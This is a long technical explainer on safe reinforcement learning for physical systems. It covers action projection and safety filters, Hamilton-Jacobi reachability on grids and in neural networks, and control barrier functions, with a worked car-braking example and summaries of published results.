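# Model-based action projection for safe reinforcement learning control, and why verification scales poorly

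## How an action is checked and projected before it is executed

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. The controller observes a system, picks an action, receives a score for the result, and gradually shifts towards actions that score well. Researchers have used the method to fly quadrotors, steer cars, move robot arms and run parts of power grids, where a bad trial can break something or hurt someone. Action projection lets the controller learn without such trials. Before each action is executed, a separate component uses a mathematical model of the system to work out where that action could lead. If the component can prove the action safe, the action passes unchanged. If not, the component executes the closest action that it can prove safe. Most authors call this component a safety filter; some call it a shield or safeguard.

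The guarantee is attractive because it covers every action, even those of a controller that has learned nothing yet. But it is hard to prove, because the proof has to account for every state the system might reach. The work grows with the state dimension, the number of continuous variables (positions, speeds, angles) needed to describe the system at one moment. A pendulum has two such variables, and a quadrotor that can fly only in a vertical plane has six. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) surveyed the field in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* and found few works on high-dimensional nonlinear systems and limited use in the real world.

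### The learning loop, and why penalties guarantee nothing

At each time step the system is in some state s. A learned rule called the policy, usually a neural network, maps s to an action a. The system then moves to a next state s′, and the algorithm receives a reward r. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return. The return is the sum r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. Because it isn't known in advance which actions lead to high rewards, the algorithm has to explore by trying actions partly at random, including very bad ones.

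Krasowski and colleagues list several problems with discouraging crashes by subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever one happens. The penalty may omit some detail, so that the policy learns unsafe behaviour that scores well. Even with a correct penalty, the trained policy can still fail in states unlike those it met in training. It may also learn to be safe but ignore the task. Finally, the policy has to crash a number of times during training before the penalty has any effect.

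A more careful approach separates safety from reward. It gives each unsafe event a cost c and maximises the return subject to a limit on the expected total cost:

E[ c(s₀, a₀) + c(s₁, a₁) + … ] ≤ B

This is the constrained Markov decision process, the standard formalism of safe reinforcement learning. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) notes that a policy can keep within the budget B in expectation and still produce isolated unsafe actions. For example, if a crash has a cost of 1 and B is 0.01, a policy that crashes in one episode out of a hundred satisfies the constraint. The average also runs over starting states, as *Safe Score Matching* (Li, Kim and Herbert, 2026) notes, so a policy may be safe from most starts and reliably unsafe from a few. Some budgets in the literature are much larger, and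 *SB-TRPO* (2025) gives 25 as an example of a typical threshold in the benchmark suite Safety Gymnasium.

*SB-TRPO* sets B to zero. Costs cannot be negative, so an expected cost of zero rules out violations, which repairs the formulation. But the algorithm still has to learn from data which policies meet the constraint, and the method is meant to make the policy safe at deployment, not during exploration.

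*A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) distinguishes the expected-cost constraint from the chance constraint, which requires the whole trajectory to stay safe with probability at least 1 − δ, and the pointwise constraint, which must hold at every time step. Action projection is meant to enforce the pointwise constraint.

Checking each action is not sufficient by itself. Tomashevskiy spreads the remaining cost budget over the remaining time steps, blocks any action whose estimated cost exceeds that step's share, and executes a fallback instead. On four simulated driving tasks, this cut the average collision rate from 0.0822 to 0.0069. The supporting theorem assumes that every state along the way offers an admissible fallback, but the method does not ensure this, and its cost estimate measures only how close other vehicles are. Securing a fallback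 in every state requires examining which states the system can still reach.

### Constraint sets, invariant sets and reachable sets

The constraint set contains every state that does not currently break a safety rule. For a car in front of a wall, that is every position short of the wall. A car one metre from the wall and moving towards it at 20 m/s is therefore in the constraint set, even though it will crash. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) does not call such states "safe" for this reason, and *Safe Value Functions* (2021) concludes that a rule that only keeps the system out of failure states step by step can become impossible to obey.

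A control-invariant set is a part of the constraint set in which some allowed action always keeps the system inside. It is robust if this holds under every allowed disturbance, such as wind or a slippery road. *Minimal Intervention Shared Control with Guaranteed Safety under Non-Convex Constraints* (2025) gives the definition for a linear system with state x, action u and disturbance w. A set S is robust control-invariant if for every x in S there is an allowed u such that

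Ax + Bu + Ew lies in S for every allowed w,

where the matrices A, B and E describe the system. The order of the quantifiers matters here. The controller commits to u before anyone knows w, so one action has to work against all disturbances.

The largest control-invariant set, which some authors call the viability kernel, is the largest set of states that any filter can keep safe. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that no stationary policy (one whose rule does not change over time) can start outside this set and stay safe forever with probability 1. Practical methods usually find a smaller set and exclude the rest of the kernel.

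Checking whether an action keeps the system inside such a set requires the reachable set, which is all the states the system could be in at a given time, over every action and disturbance under consideration. *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) reduces safety verification to checking that the reachable set and the unsafe region do not overlap. The reachable set of a nonlinear system generally cannot be computed exactly, so the methods compute an over-approximation, a larger set that contains the true one. If this larger set does not overlap the unsafe region, neither does the true set. If it does overlap, the true set may or may not, and the filter has to reject the action either way. Rejecting safe actions or states is called conservatism, and a coarser over-approximation causes more of it.

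### The safety function and the induction behind the guarantee

Krasowski and colleagues combine all of this into one function φ, which takes a state and an action and returns 1 if the verification method has proved the pair safe, and 0 otherwise. The safe action set in state s consists of the actions with φ(s, a) = 1, and a state is provably safe if this set is not empty. The function may return 0 for a safe action but must never return 1 for an unsafe one.

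For φ(s, a) to be 1, every possible next state s′ has to meet two conditions. It breaks no safety rule, and it has a verified safe action of its own. A naive check leaves out the second condition, and the guarantee depends on it:

1. The system starts in a provably safe state, so at least one verified action exists.
2. The filter executes a verified action. Whatever the disturbance does, the next state breaks no rule and again has a verified action, so it is provably safe as well.
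3. The same argument applies to that state, and to the one after it.

By induction, the system never leaves the constraint set. If the episode has a fixed end, the last state only has to satisfy the constraints, since no action follows it. The argument doesn't depend on the policy, so a network with random weights is exactly as safe behind the filter as a fully trained one. The two are likely to differ only in performance and in the intervention rate, which is the share of time steps in which the filter changes the action. Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, give the same argument for systems with finitely many states. In their version, an action passes only if every state it could lead to is one where a fallback safety controller still has an action available.

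This definition is circular, because safe actions are those that lead to safe states and safe states are those with safe actions, so some states must be proved safe in another way. Krasowski and colleagues describe two methods. In the first, an engineer computes a control-invariant set in advance, and the filter then only has to check that the reachable set one step ahead lies inside it. In the second, the filter predicts at run time what would happen if the proposed action were applied for one step and a planned sequence of actions after that. It checks that all reachable states stay within the constraint set until they arrive in a terminal set already proved safe, for example standing still. The first method does most of the computing before deployment, while the second adds computing to every time step.

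The prediction also has to extend far enough ahead. When the backup is braking, *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) requires the verification to cover a time span (the horizon) longer than the vehicle takes to stop under maximum braking.

### The projection problem

When the policy proposes an action a that fails the check, projection solves

minimise ‖ã − a‖² over all ã with φ(s, ã) = 1

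and executes the solution ã. If a is already safe, the closest safe action is a itself and nothing changes. The squared Euclidean distance is the choice of Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, and other distances are possible. For an action that combines a steering angle with an acceleration, the scaling of the two decides which of them the filter sacrifices first.

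The difficulty of projection depends on the shape of the safe action set. A quadratic program minimises a quadratic function subject to linear equations and inequalities. Squared distance is quadratic, so if linear inequalities describe the safe action set, projection is a convex quadratic program, which standard solvers handle in time polynomial in the size of the problem. A set is convex if the line segment between any two of its points stays inside it. If the safe action set is closed and convex, exactly one point in it is closest to any proposed action, so the filter has only one possible output.

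Markgraf and colleagues assume that the safe set is convex and call the assumption mild, because in practice engineers construct safe sets as convex inner approximations anyway. Li and colleagues stress that the true set of safe actions is non-convex and in general disconnected. Both are right, because the first claim is about the approximation and the second is about the true set. For example, a drone heading for a pillar can swerve left or right but cannot fly straight on, so a convex approximation has to drop one of the two sides. The solver can handle the convex set, but the approximation is conservative because it excludes safe actions.

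### A car and a wall

A car is 10 m from a wall and moving towards it at 5 m/s. Its brakes can slow it by at most 2 m/s², and each action lasts one second. The state consists of the distance d to the wall and the speed v. At speed v the car needs v²/(2 · 2) = v²/4 metres to stop, so the largest control-invariant set consists of the states with v²/4 ≤ d. The car initially needs 6.25 m to stop and has 10 m, so it starts safe.

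The policy proposes to accelerate at +1 m/s². Over the next second the car would cover 5.5 m and end up 4.5 m from the wall at 6 m/s. It would not have collided by then, so a filter that checked only the constraint set would allow the action. But stopping from 6 m/s takes 36/4 = 9 m. Even with full braking from that moment, the car would hit the wall about 0.9 seconds later, at roughly 4.2 m/s.

To find the closest safe action, write a for the acceleration. After one second the speed is 5 + a and the remaining distance is 10 − (5 + a/2) = 5 − a/2. The next state lies in the invariant set if

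(5 + a)²/4 ≤ 5 − a/2, or after rearranging, a² + 12a + 5 ≤ 0.

The larger root of a² + 12a + 5 = 0 is −6 + √31, about −0.43. The safe action set therefore runs from −2 (full braking) to −0.43, and projection turns the proposed +1 into −0.43 m/s². A quadratic program needs linear constraints, but this inequality is quadratic in a. Because there is only one action variable, the safe set is an interval, so two linear bounds can replace the inequality exactly and make the problem a quadratic program.

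After that second the car is 5.2 m from the wall and needs 5.2 m to stop, so it is on the edge of the invariant set, where only full braking is safe. Krasowski and colleagues saw the same effect in their experiments. Projecting to the boundary often leaves a small safe action set for the next step, and a few unsafe proposals in a row shrink it quickly. Small numerical errors at the boundary also left some of their projection problems without a solution, in which case the filter has to reuse an earlier solution or call a fallback controller. They suggest projecting to a point slightly inside the boundary, which for the car would mean braking a little harder than −0.43.

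### Replacement and masking

Projection is one of three classes into which Krasowski and colleagues sort provably safe methods, according to how each adapts the action. Action replacement executes some safe action without regard to its distance from the proposal. It may come from a fallback controller, which in the example would brake at −2 m/s², or from a random draw, which could land anywhere between −2 and −0.43. Action masking steps in earlier and lets the policy choose only from the safe action set in the first place. Where the policy picks from a finite list, masking deletes the unsafe entries. For continuous actions the authors propose to rescale the full range onto the safe one. If the car's accelerations run from −2 to +2, the proposal of +1 lies three quarters of the way up, and three quarters of the way up the safe range is about −0.82. (Their formula requires both ranges to be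 boxes with the same centre, which these are not, so the figure only illustrates the idea.)

The classes differ in how much the filter must know about the safe action set. Replacement can use a fallback controller, which supplies one safe action and is the only option when there is too little time to compute the set. Projection must find the safe action nearest to the one the policy proposed. Masking needs all or much of the set, because a policy limited to one or two actions has little to explore. In the paper's benchmarks, all three kept the system safe, and replacement had the best learning performance on average.

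Replacement was the most common class among the 47 works that Krasowski and colleagues collected. *X-Safe* (2026), which proposes a masking method for robot arms, describes projection as dominant for continuous action spaces. Both can be true because the 47 works include systems with finite lists of actions, where a distance between actions may have no meaning.

### What the guarantee assumes

The induction holds only if the initial state is safe. A car that starts 10 m from the wall at 7 m/s needs 12.25 m to stop, so no filter can prevent it from hitting the wall.

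The filter also needs sensors that measure the state within a known error. If the distance sensor may overestimate by up to 0.5 m, the filter has to use 9.5 m instead of 10 m, and the largest safe acceleration drops from −0.43 to −0.61 m/s². Krasowski and colleagues observe that perception must be verified too. For a system that relies on cameras, this means establishing that the perception software's errors stay within the bounds.

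Disturbances must also be bounded, because a hard guarantee is generally impossible otherwise. If the actual acceleration can differ from the commanded one by up to 0.2 m/s² in either direction, the car may gain speed when it should not, and its brakes may deliver only 1.8 m/s², so the limit moves to −0.83. Gaussian noise, the usual textbook model, has no bound, so an engineer who wants a proof has to truncate it. Other people are a harder disturbance to handle, because a parked car can do nothing to prevent another driver from hitting it. Researchers therefore often weaken the specification to legal or passive safety, which excludes unavoidable violations caused by others.

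The most demanding assumption is that the model covers everything the real car can do, a property called conformance. Every proof above is about the model and carries over to the real car only if this assumption holds. A model is reachset-conformant if its reachable set contains that of the real system at every time step in every test case. *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024) treats this as necessary and sufficient for transferring safety properties from the model to the system.

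Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026), in *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*, explain that ordinary model fitting does not guarantee reachset conformance because it minimises the average prediction error without limiting how far the real system may stray from the prediction. They keep the fitted model and add uncertainty sets just large enough for it to reproduce every recorded measurement, using a linear program to find the sets that keep the reachable sets small. They also work with stricter relations than reachset conformance. The strictest, simulation conformance, requires that when the model is restarted at each measured state, the measured next state and output lie among those the model allows. This is close to what the safety induction uses, because the induction proceeds one step at a time from the current state.

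Because recordings are finite, one can check conformance for the given samples but not prove it in general, as *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* notes. Lützow and colleagues therefore add bounds on the probability that the model also covers unseen behaviour. The "hard" guarantee of action projection is thus a proof about a model plus, at best, a statistical statement about the model's fit. This is still better than penalty methods, where the statistical statement concerns the policy itself and lapses with every training update. However, bounds on the model's coverage generally assume that new behaviour comes from the same distribution as the recordings, and an exploring policy can drive the system into situations that the recordings hardly represent.

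## Computing the safe set on a grid with Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

A braking formula gave the largest control-invariant set for the car in front of the wall, but most systems have no such formula. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability instead computes the set numerically on a grid that covers the state space. *Reachability-Based Safe Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Akametalu, Kaynama and colleagues, 2014) used it to keep a quadrotor safe during learning. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, 2017) extended the method and tested it in further flights.

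Fisac and colleagues describe the quadrotor by two variables, altitude and vertical speed, and leave sideways motion to a separate on-board controller. The vertical acceleration in their model is

k·u − 9.8 + k₀ + w,

where u is the thrust command (between 0 and 1), k and k₀ are constants measured with the vehicle on a scale, and w is a disturbance that stands for everything the model omits. Initially they assume only that w lies between −1.5 and +1.5 m/s². The floor is at 0 m and the ceiling at 2.8 m, and the vehicle must touch neither.

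### From the distance to failure to the safe set

The method starts with a signed distance l(x) that measures how far the state x is from failure, positive inside the constraint set and negative outside. At an altitude of 2.5 m, l is 0.3 because the ceiling is 0.3 m away. Vertical speed does not affect l, so a quadrotor falling fast at 1 m has the same l as one hovering there.

A game between the controller and the disturbance accounts for the speed. The outcome of a flight is the smallest value of l during it, so a negative outcome means a crash. The controller maximizes the outcome and the disturbance minimizes it. The value V(x) is the outcome when both play optimally from x. If V(x) is at least zero, the controller can avoid a crash under any disturbance within the bounds.

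To find V, the method first considers a game that ends at a fixed time T. Its value V(x, t) satisfies the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation:

0 = min{ l(x) − V(x, t),  ∂V/∂t + max over u, min over w of ∇V · f(x, u, w) },  with V(x, T) = l(x)

The function f(x, u, w) is the rate at which the state changes, and the gradient ∇V contains the slope of V along each state variable, so their product is the rate at which V changes as the state moves. The max-min expression, or Hamiltonian, is the best such rate the controller can achieve against the worst disturbance. The term ∂V/∂t adds the change in V due to time alone. The difference l − V is never negative, because the smallest distance over the flight cannot exceed the distance now. Since the smaller of l − V and the total rate of change is zero, at every point either the vehicle is at its closest to failure now or V stays constant under optimal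 play.

The solver works backwards from time T, when no time is left and V equals l at every grid point. It takes a small step back in time and updates each point, using its neighbours to estimate the slopes of V. V falls wherever the disturbance can force the system closer to failure. When further steps no longer change V inside the safe set, the result holds for an unlimited horizon, and the states with V ≥ 0 form the largest robust control-invariant set. The constraint set can be any closed set, so a drone facing a pillar can still pass on either side.

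We can check the equation by hand for the car. When the car is at distance d from the wall and moving towards it at speed v, it needs v²/4 metres to stop under full braking, so V = d − v²/4. The slope of V is 1 along d and −v/2 along v. The distance changes at the rate −v and the speed at the rate a, so V changes at the rate −v − va/2. The best choice, a = −2, makes this rate zero, as the equation requires. At 10 m and 5 m/s, V is 3.75, which is the distance in metres left to the wall if the car brakes fully.

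### Override or projection

Fisac and colleagues execute the learned action as long as V(x) > 0. Otherwise they execute the action u* that attains the maximum in the Hamiltonian. This is action replacement, since u* does not depend on what the policy proposed. They remark that projection would in principle have been enough:

minimise ‖ũ − u‖² over all ũ with ∇V · f(x, ũ, w) ≥ 0 for every allowed w

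The constraint is that V must not decrease. In the model of Akametalu and colleagues, the action enters f linearly and the disturbance is additive, so the constraint is a single linear inequality in ũ. If the action limits are also linear, the projection is a quadratic program.

However, projection that starts only at the edge of the safe set has few actions to choose from. Wherever V is below l, the Hamiltonian in the converged equation is exactly zero, so only the maximising actions satisfy the constraint. For the car, the only such action is full braking. Projection still helps when part of the action has no effect on V. A drone about to hit the floor needs full upward thrust, but projection can leave its sideways command unchanged.

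A filter that acts once per time step can instead require V ≥ 0 at every possible next state. With V = d − v²/4, this is the inequality that changed the proposed +1 m/s² to −0.43 m/s² in the car example, so the stored values work for either kind of filter. Fisac and colleagues preferred to replace the proposed action with u* because u* produces the greatest predicted increase in V, which gives some protection if the model is wrong.

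### What happened in flight

In the first flight, Fisac and colleagues set all the weights of the learned controller to zero, so it initially let the quadrotor fall. When the quadrotor reached the edge of the safe set, the safety controller commanded full thrust and brought it to a hover just above the floor. The two controllers then alternated rapidly for some time, and the learned one made little progress. After about 40 seconds the learned controller managed to climb. After 60 seconds it roughly followed a reference height that switched between 1.5 m and 0.1 m, and the quadrotor never hit the floor.

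The initial disturbance bound was deliberately wide, which made the safe set small. In the second flight, the system therefore fitted a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts a function and its uncertainty, to the measured disturbances. The model's 95% interval became the new bound at each grid point, and recomputing the safe set took about two seconds. The first update used only 10 seconds of data and produced a set that was too large. An additional check limited the effect of this error by applying u* even inside the safe set when new measurements made the bound doubtful at the current state. With 20 seconds of data, the bound improved and normal flight resumed.

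This retreat makes sense because every set V ≥ α, with α at least zero, is also robust control-invariant. If the model is wrong near the floor but right higher up, the vehicle can stay within a smaller set on whose edge the model still holds. The grid already contains all of these sets. But the full guarantee requires the bound to hold along the whole edge of one of them, and the check made during flight covers only the current state.

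For the third flight, they aimed a fan at the quadrotor from the side. Holding it steady against the airflow took extra control effort, which disturbed its vertical motion. The check kept the quadrotor out of the airflow, and without it the quadrotor struck the ground repeatedly. The crashes came from the sideways dynamics, which the two-variable model leaves out. Akametalu and colleagues had seen a similar failure with a three-variable model that included rotor speed. Their quadrotor hit the ground twice when they used a disturbance bound ten times too narrow and no check.

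### The cost of each additional variable

Adding the missing variables to the model would address part of this problem, but each one multiplies the number of grid points. The table lists the memory needed to store one copy of V at 4 bytes per grid point.

| State dimension | Example | 100 points per axis | 31 points per axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Quadrotor, vertical flight | 40 kB | 3.8 kB |
| 4 | Cart balancing a pole | 400 MB | 3.7 MB |
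| 6 | Quadrotor in a vertical plane | 4 TB | 3.6 GB |
| 12 | Quadrotor in full flight | 4 × 10²⁴ bytes | 3.2 × 10¹⁸ bytes |

A coarser grid saves memory but loses detail. Over the 2.8 m between floor and ceiling, 100 points are about 3 cm apart and 31 points are about 9 cm apart. Even with 31 points per dimension, a twelve-dimensional grid needs more than three million terabytes.

Computing time grows in the same way, because the solver updates every point at every step. *Online Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (Weekly and Bayen, 2026) reports that earlier applications typically took minutes to hours to compute each case before deployment and then looked up the stored result. It gives four dimensions as the limit for this kind of solver. The limit was about two dimensions for systems that update the safe set while running, according to *Scalable Learning of Safety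 Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Herbert, Choi and colleagues, 2021).

Weekly and Bayen wrote a new solver for graphics processors that is 6 to 17 times faster than an existing GPU library. On one workstation card, it solves a three-dimensional aircraft pursuit problem with 51 points per axis in 9 milliseconds. A four-dimensional pursuit problem takes 16 milliseconds with 31 points per axis and 222 milliseconds with 51. The finer grid has about 7 times as many points but takes over 13 times as long, partly because closer points require shorter time steps. With 31 points per axis, the solver can recompute a four-dimensional safe set about 60 times a second, which is fast enough for a control loop. But Weekly and Bayen conclude that they "only move the constants", because the number of grid points still grows exponentially with dimension. At the same speed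 per point, a grid with 31 points per axis would take about 16 seconds in six dimensions and more than 400 years in twelve, even with unlimited memory.

Their tests also show how much the computed set depends on numerical settings. In the four-dimensional problem, their unsafe set was initially 7.1–7.5% smaller than the reference library's. The two programs smoothed the solution differently and made different assumptions about values beyond the edge of the grid. When both settings were matched, the difference fell to 0.3–0.6%. Grid solutions approach the true V as the grid becomes finer, but on any finite grid the computed safe set may be slightly too large. Unlike an over-approximation, it therefore doesn't guarantee safety for states very close to its boundary unless the engineer adds a margin for the numerical error.

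### Splitting the system

Decomposition avoids the large grid by splitting the problem into several small ones. The usual model of a quadrotor near hover has ten variables: position, speed, tilt and tilt rate along each of two horizontal axes, plus altitude and vertical speed. Near hover, motion along one axis hardly affects motion along the others, so the model can be treated as two four-dimensional systems and one two-dimensional system. With 100 points per variable, the three grids need about 800 MB in total, compared with 4 × 10²⁰ bytes for the ten-dimensional grid.

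Herbert and colleagues combine decomposition with grids with adaptive resolution, and they start each new computation from the previous solution. In simulations of two- and ten-dimensional quadrotors in wind, these methods made updates of the safe set at least ten times faster than in earlier work.

This only works for systems that divide into self-contained parts. A quadrotor in fast flight tilts steeply, which accelerates it sideways but also reduces its lift, so its sideways and vertical motion can no longer be treated separately. The two-variable model in the flight experiments relied on a similar separation, which the fan disrupted.

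### Replacing the grid with a neural network

DeepReach, which Somil Bansal and Claire Tomlin introduced in 2021, stores V in a neural network V_θ(x, t) instead of a table. Nobody needs to know the correct values in advance, because the equation itself provides the training signal. At random states and times, the training program computes the slopes of the network and inserts them into the right-hand side of the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation. The exact V would give zero everywhere, so the size of the result, called the residual, can serve as the loss:

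loss = average of | min{ l − V_θ,  ∂V_θ/∂t + H(x, ∇V_θ) } |

where H is the Hamiltonian. A version of the loss in *Implicit DeepReach Without Implicit Differentiation* (2026) squares the residual and adds a second term for the condition V(x, T) = l(x). Later variants make that term unnecessary by defining V_θ(x, t) as l(x) + (T − t) · N_θ(x, t), where N_θ is the network's output. At t = T this equals l whatever the weights are. Training begins near T and gradually extends backwards in time, like the grid solver.

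A neural network needs far less memory than a grid. For a quadrotor with 13 variables, *ConDR* (Givens, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) uses a network with three layers of 512 neurons, which has fewer than a million weights and fits into 4 MB. According to *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026), memory and training compute depend mainly on how complicated V is and much less on the state dimension. But V usually becomes more complicated as a system gains variables. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (Dallas, Lew and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepReach needs a lot of data and has particular difficulty with high-dimensional systems whose dynamics and constraints are complex.

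A small residual does not prevent dangerous errors either. DeepReach penalises errors in both directions equally, so V_θ may lie above the true V, making unsafe states appear safe. Givens and colleagues change the loss to push V_θ below the true value by a small margin ε. They prove that the exact solution of their modified equation never exceeds V and falls short of it by at most ε times the remaining time, but the trained network only approximates that solution. In the three- and six-dimensional tests, which had grid solutions for comparison, V_θ was at or below V in 96% and 99% of states, compared with 66% and 47% for DeepReach.

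They then used each network as a safety filter that overrode the proposed action with the network's own u* whenever V_θ ≤ 0. The table shows how many simulated runs ended in a collision.

| System | State dimension | No filter | DeepReach | ConDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two aircraft, relative position | 3 | 26.5% | 8.3% | 4.7% |
| Two aircraft, absolute positions | 6 | 18.2% | 11.8% | 9.6% |
| Three cars | 9 | 15.5% | 12.6% | 4.2% |
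| Quadrotor and a cylinder | 13 | 8.5% | 8.1% | 5.2% |

Some of these runs may have started in states from which no controller could stay safe. For the two aircraft, Givens and colleagues therefore also chose starting states that the grid solution had shown to be safe. From those states, ConDR collided in at most 0.4% of runs in three dimensions. In six dimensions it still collided in 2.1% of runs against a simple pursuer and 7.8% against a learned one, although it had misclassified very few unsafe states. This is probably because the override chooses its action using the slopes of V_θ, which can be wrong even where the sign of V_θ is right.

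*Contract2Reach* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests systems with up to 40 dimensions and measures the share of states labelled safe from which the network's own controller fails. For the original DeepReach, this was 3.7% on a 13-dimensional quadrotor and 6.6% on a 40-dimensional test system. A variant that also trains on trajectories from a planner reduced these to 0.14% and 0.25%. The paper's own method, which replaces the residual with a sequence of regression problems, reached 0.24% and 3.0%. A low dimension does not guarantee a good result. On a vertical drone simple enough for a grid solver, the original DeepReach labelled nearly the whole state space safe, and its controller failed from 81% of the states it labelled safe.

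The 40-dimensional system's special structure gives it a semi-analytic solution, which Lee and colleagues used to check the shape of the safe set on 100 two-dimensional slices. The planner-trained variant, despite its 0.25%, had the wrong number of boundary curves on 72 slices and no boundary at all on 9. Contract2Reach had the wrong number on 27. Such slices make up a negligible part of the 40-dimensional volume, so they hardly affect an average over random states. None of the 9-, 13- and 40-dimensional problems in these two papers includes a disturbance, so their results concern control-invariance without the robustness that the quadrotor flights required.

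### Statistical checks on the network

Because training gives no bound on the error of V_θ, researchers test the finished network on random samples. *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (Lin and Bansal, 2023) applies such a test to simulated trajectories. Givens and colleagues apply the same statistics to the residual. They draw 200,000 random pairs of state and time, measure how far each violates the equation in the unsafe direction, and sort the results. They take δ to be the value at rank 198,137, slightly above the 99th percentile, so with 99.9% confidence the violation stays below δ on 99% of the sampled domain.

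The filter can then allow for the error by treating states as unsafe when V_θ ≤ δT instead of V_θ ≤ 0. For the 13-dimensional quadrotor, this enlarged unsafe set filled 7.1% of the state space with ConDR and 12.4% with DeepReach. For the three cars, the figures were 24.7% and 37.9%, so a less accurate network also produces a more conservative filter. If the bound δ held everywhere, the enlarged set would contain every unsafe state, but the bound holds on only 99% of the domain, so this containment is not proven.

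Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues (2026), in *From Global to Local*, use scenario optimisation, which gives the number of samples needed for a required level of risk:

N ≥ (2/ε) · (ln(1/β) + k)

Here ε is the accepted probability of a violation, β is the probability that the test gives a misleading result, and k is the number of quantities fitted to the samples. For ε = 0.01, β = 0.001 and k = 1, about 1,600 samples are enough, but lowering ε to one in a million raises the requirement to about 16 million. The state dimension does not appear in the formula, so the approach remains feasible for the 12-dimensional drone races that Smith and colleagues simulate. In these simulations, the drone follows the learned policy inside the statistically certified region, and a planner steers it back when it leaves.

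Like the bounds on a model's conformance, this guarantee holds only for states drawn from the same distribution as the samples. If high rewards lie near the edge of the safe set, the policy will repeatedly return there, where errors in V_θ matter most. The 40-dimensional slices show that a network can get parts of this edge badly wrong and still score well on average.

*Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* (2025) formally proves a bound on the residual over the whole domain of interest, which gives guaranteed over- and under-approximations of the reachable set. The proof must cover every state in the domain, so a high state dimension can again become an obstacle, this time to verifying the network.

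## Projecting actions with a control barrier function

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability finds the largest control-invariant set, but it needs a grid or a trained network. A filter can also work with a smaller control-invariant set if an engineer has a formula for it. A control barrier function is such a formula, a function h of the state that is positive inside the set, zero on its edge and negative outside. Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions*, added a filter based on one to a learning agent in simulations of a pendulum and a car in traffic. The filtered agents stayed within their limits throughout training, and the filter only had to solve a small optimisation problem at each time step. But the method assumes a valid h is available, and finding one is usually the hard part.

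### How fast the safety margin may shrink

The value of h serves as a safety margin. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, require that in every state some allowed action satisfies

rate of change of h ≥ −α(h),

where α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. Far inside the set h may fall quickly, near the edge it may fall only slowly, and on the edge it must not fall at all. If α(h) = κh for some constant κ, the margin never drops below h(0)·e^(−κt), which stays positive forever. Outside the set h is negative, so the condition forces it to rise. A system that noise or a modelling error has pushed out therefore moves back towards the set.

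For the car in front of the wall, the value function V = d − v²/4, which changes at the rate −v − va/2, can serve as h. Some older barrier methods required that h never decrease in any state, which for the car would mean full braking at any distance. With α(h) = h, the control barrier condition is a ≤ 2h/v − 2. At 10 m and 5 m/s, h is 3.75, so the filter would change the proposed +1 m/s² to −0.5. With α(h) = 2h, the limit is exactly +1, so the proposal passes unchanged. This is safe if the filter rechecks continuously, but if it holds the action for a full second, the car can no longer stop in time. The condition applies only at a single instant, so a filter that acts at intervals needs short steps or a version of the condition that covers the whole step.

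Krasowski and colleagues omit the minus sign and print the condition as a rate of change of at least α(h). Ames and colleagues include the sign. It is needed because, without it, the car at 10 m would have to brake at 3.5 m/s², which is harder than its brakes allow, even though it is in no danger.

Ames and colleagues also prove a converse. If some controller keeps the system inside a closed and bounded set, and h describes that set with a gradient that does not vanish on the edge, then h satisfies the barrier condition for some α. In principle, an engineer therefore loses little by working with barrier functions.

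### From the condition to a quadratic program

The rate of change of h is its gradient times the rate of change of the state. In many mechanical systems the action enters the dynamics linearly, because motors produce forces and torques that simply add up:

rate of change of x = f(x) + g(x)a

Inserting this into the barrier condition gives

∇h · g(x)a ≥ −α(h) − ∇h · f(x).

The current state is known when the filter runs, so a is the only unknown in the condition. The condition therefore has the form p·a ≥ q, which is linear in the action even if f, g and h are nonlinear in the state. If the action limits are also linear, as they usually are, projection is again a quadratic program.

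With one barrier function and no action limits, the program has a closed-form solution. If the proposal a already satisfies p·a ≥ q, nothing changes. Otherwise the closest safe action lies on the boundary p·ã = q, and the shortest way there is perpendicular to the boundary, which is the direction of p. So ã = a + λp for some λ. Inserting this into p·ã = q gives λ = (q − p·a)/‖p‖², and therefore

ã = a + max(0, (q − p·a)/‖p‖²) · p.

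If p = (1, 2), q = 3 and the proposed action is a = (1, 0), then p·a = 1, which is 2 short of q. Since ‖p‖² = 5, λ = 2/5 = 0.4 and the projected action is (1.4, 0.8). This action meets the constraint exactly, because 1.4 + 2 · 0.8 = 3. The second component changes twice as much as the first because it has twice the effect on safety.

With action limits or several barrier functions, the filter has to run a solver, but the program stays small. Its unknowns are the components of the action, so a quadrotor with 13 state variables and four rotors gives a program with four unknowns. The state dimension only affects how much computation it takes to evaluate h, its gradient and the model.

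### Training behind the filter

Cheng and colleagues use a version of the condition for whole time steps:

h(next state) ≥ (1 − η) · h(current state)

The constant η, between 0 and 1, is the share of the margin that one step may use. This version gives an inequality that is linear in the action only if h is a linear function of the state plus a constant. (The braking formula contains v², which is why the one-second car problem had a quadratic constraint.) The method therefore uses only linear barrier functions, each of which puts a flat boundary on the safe set.

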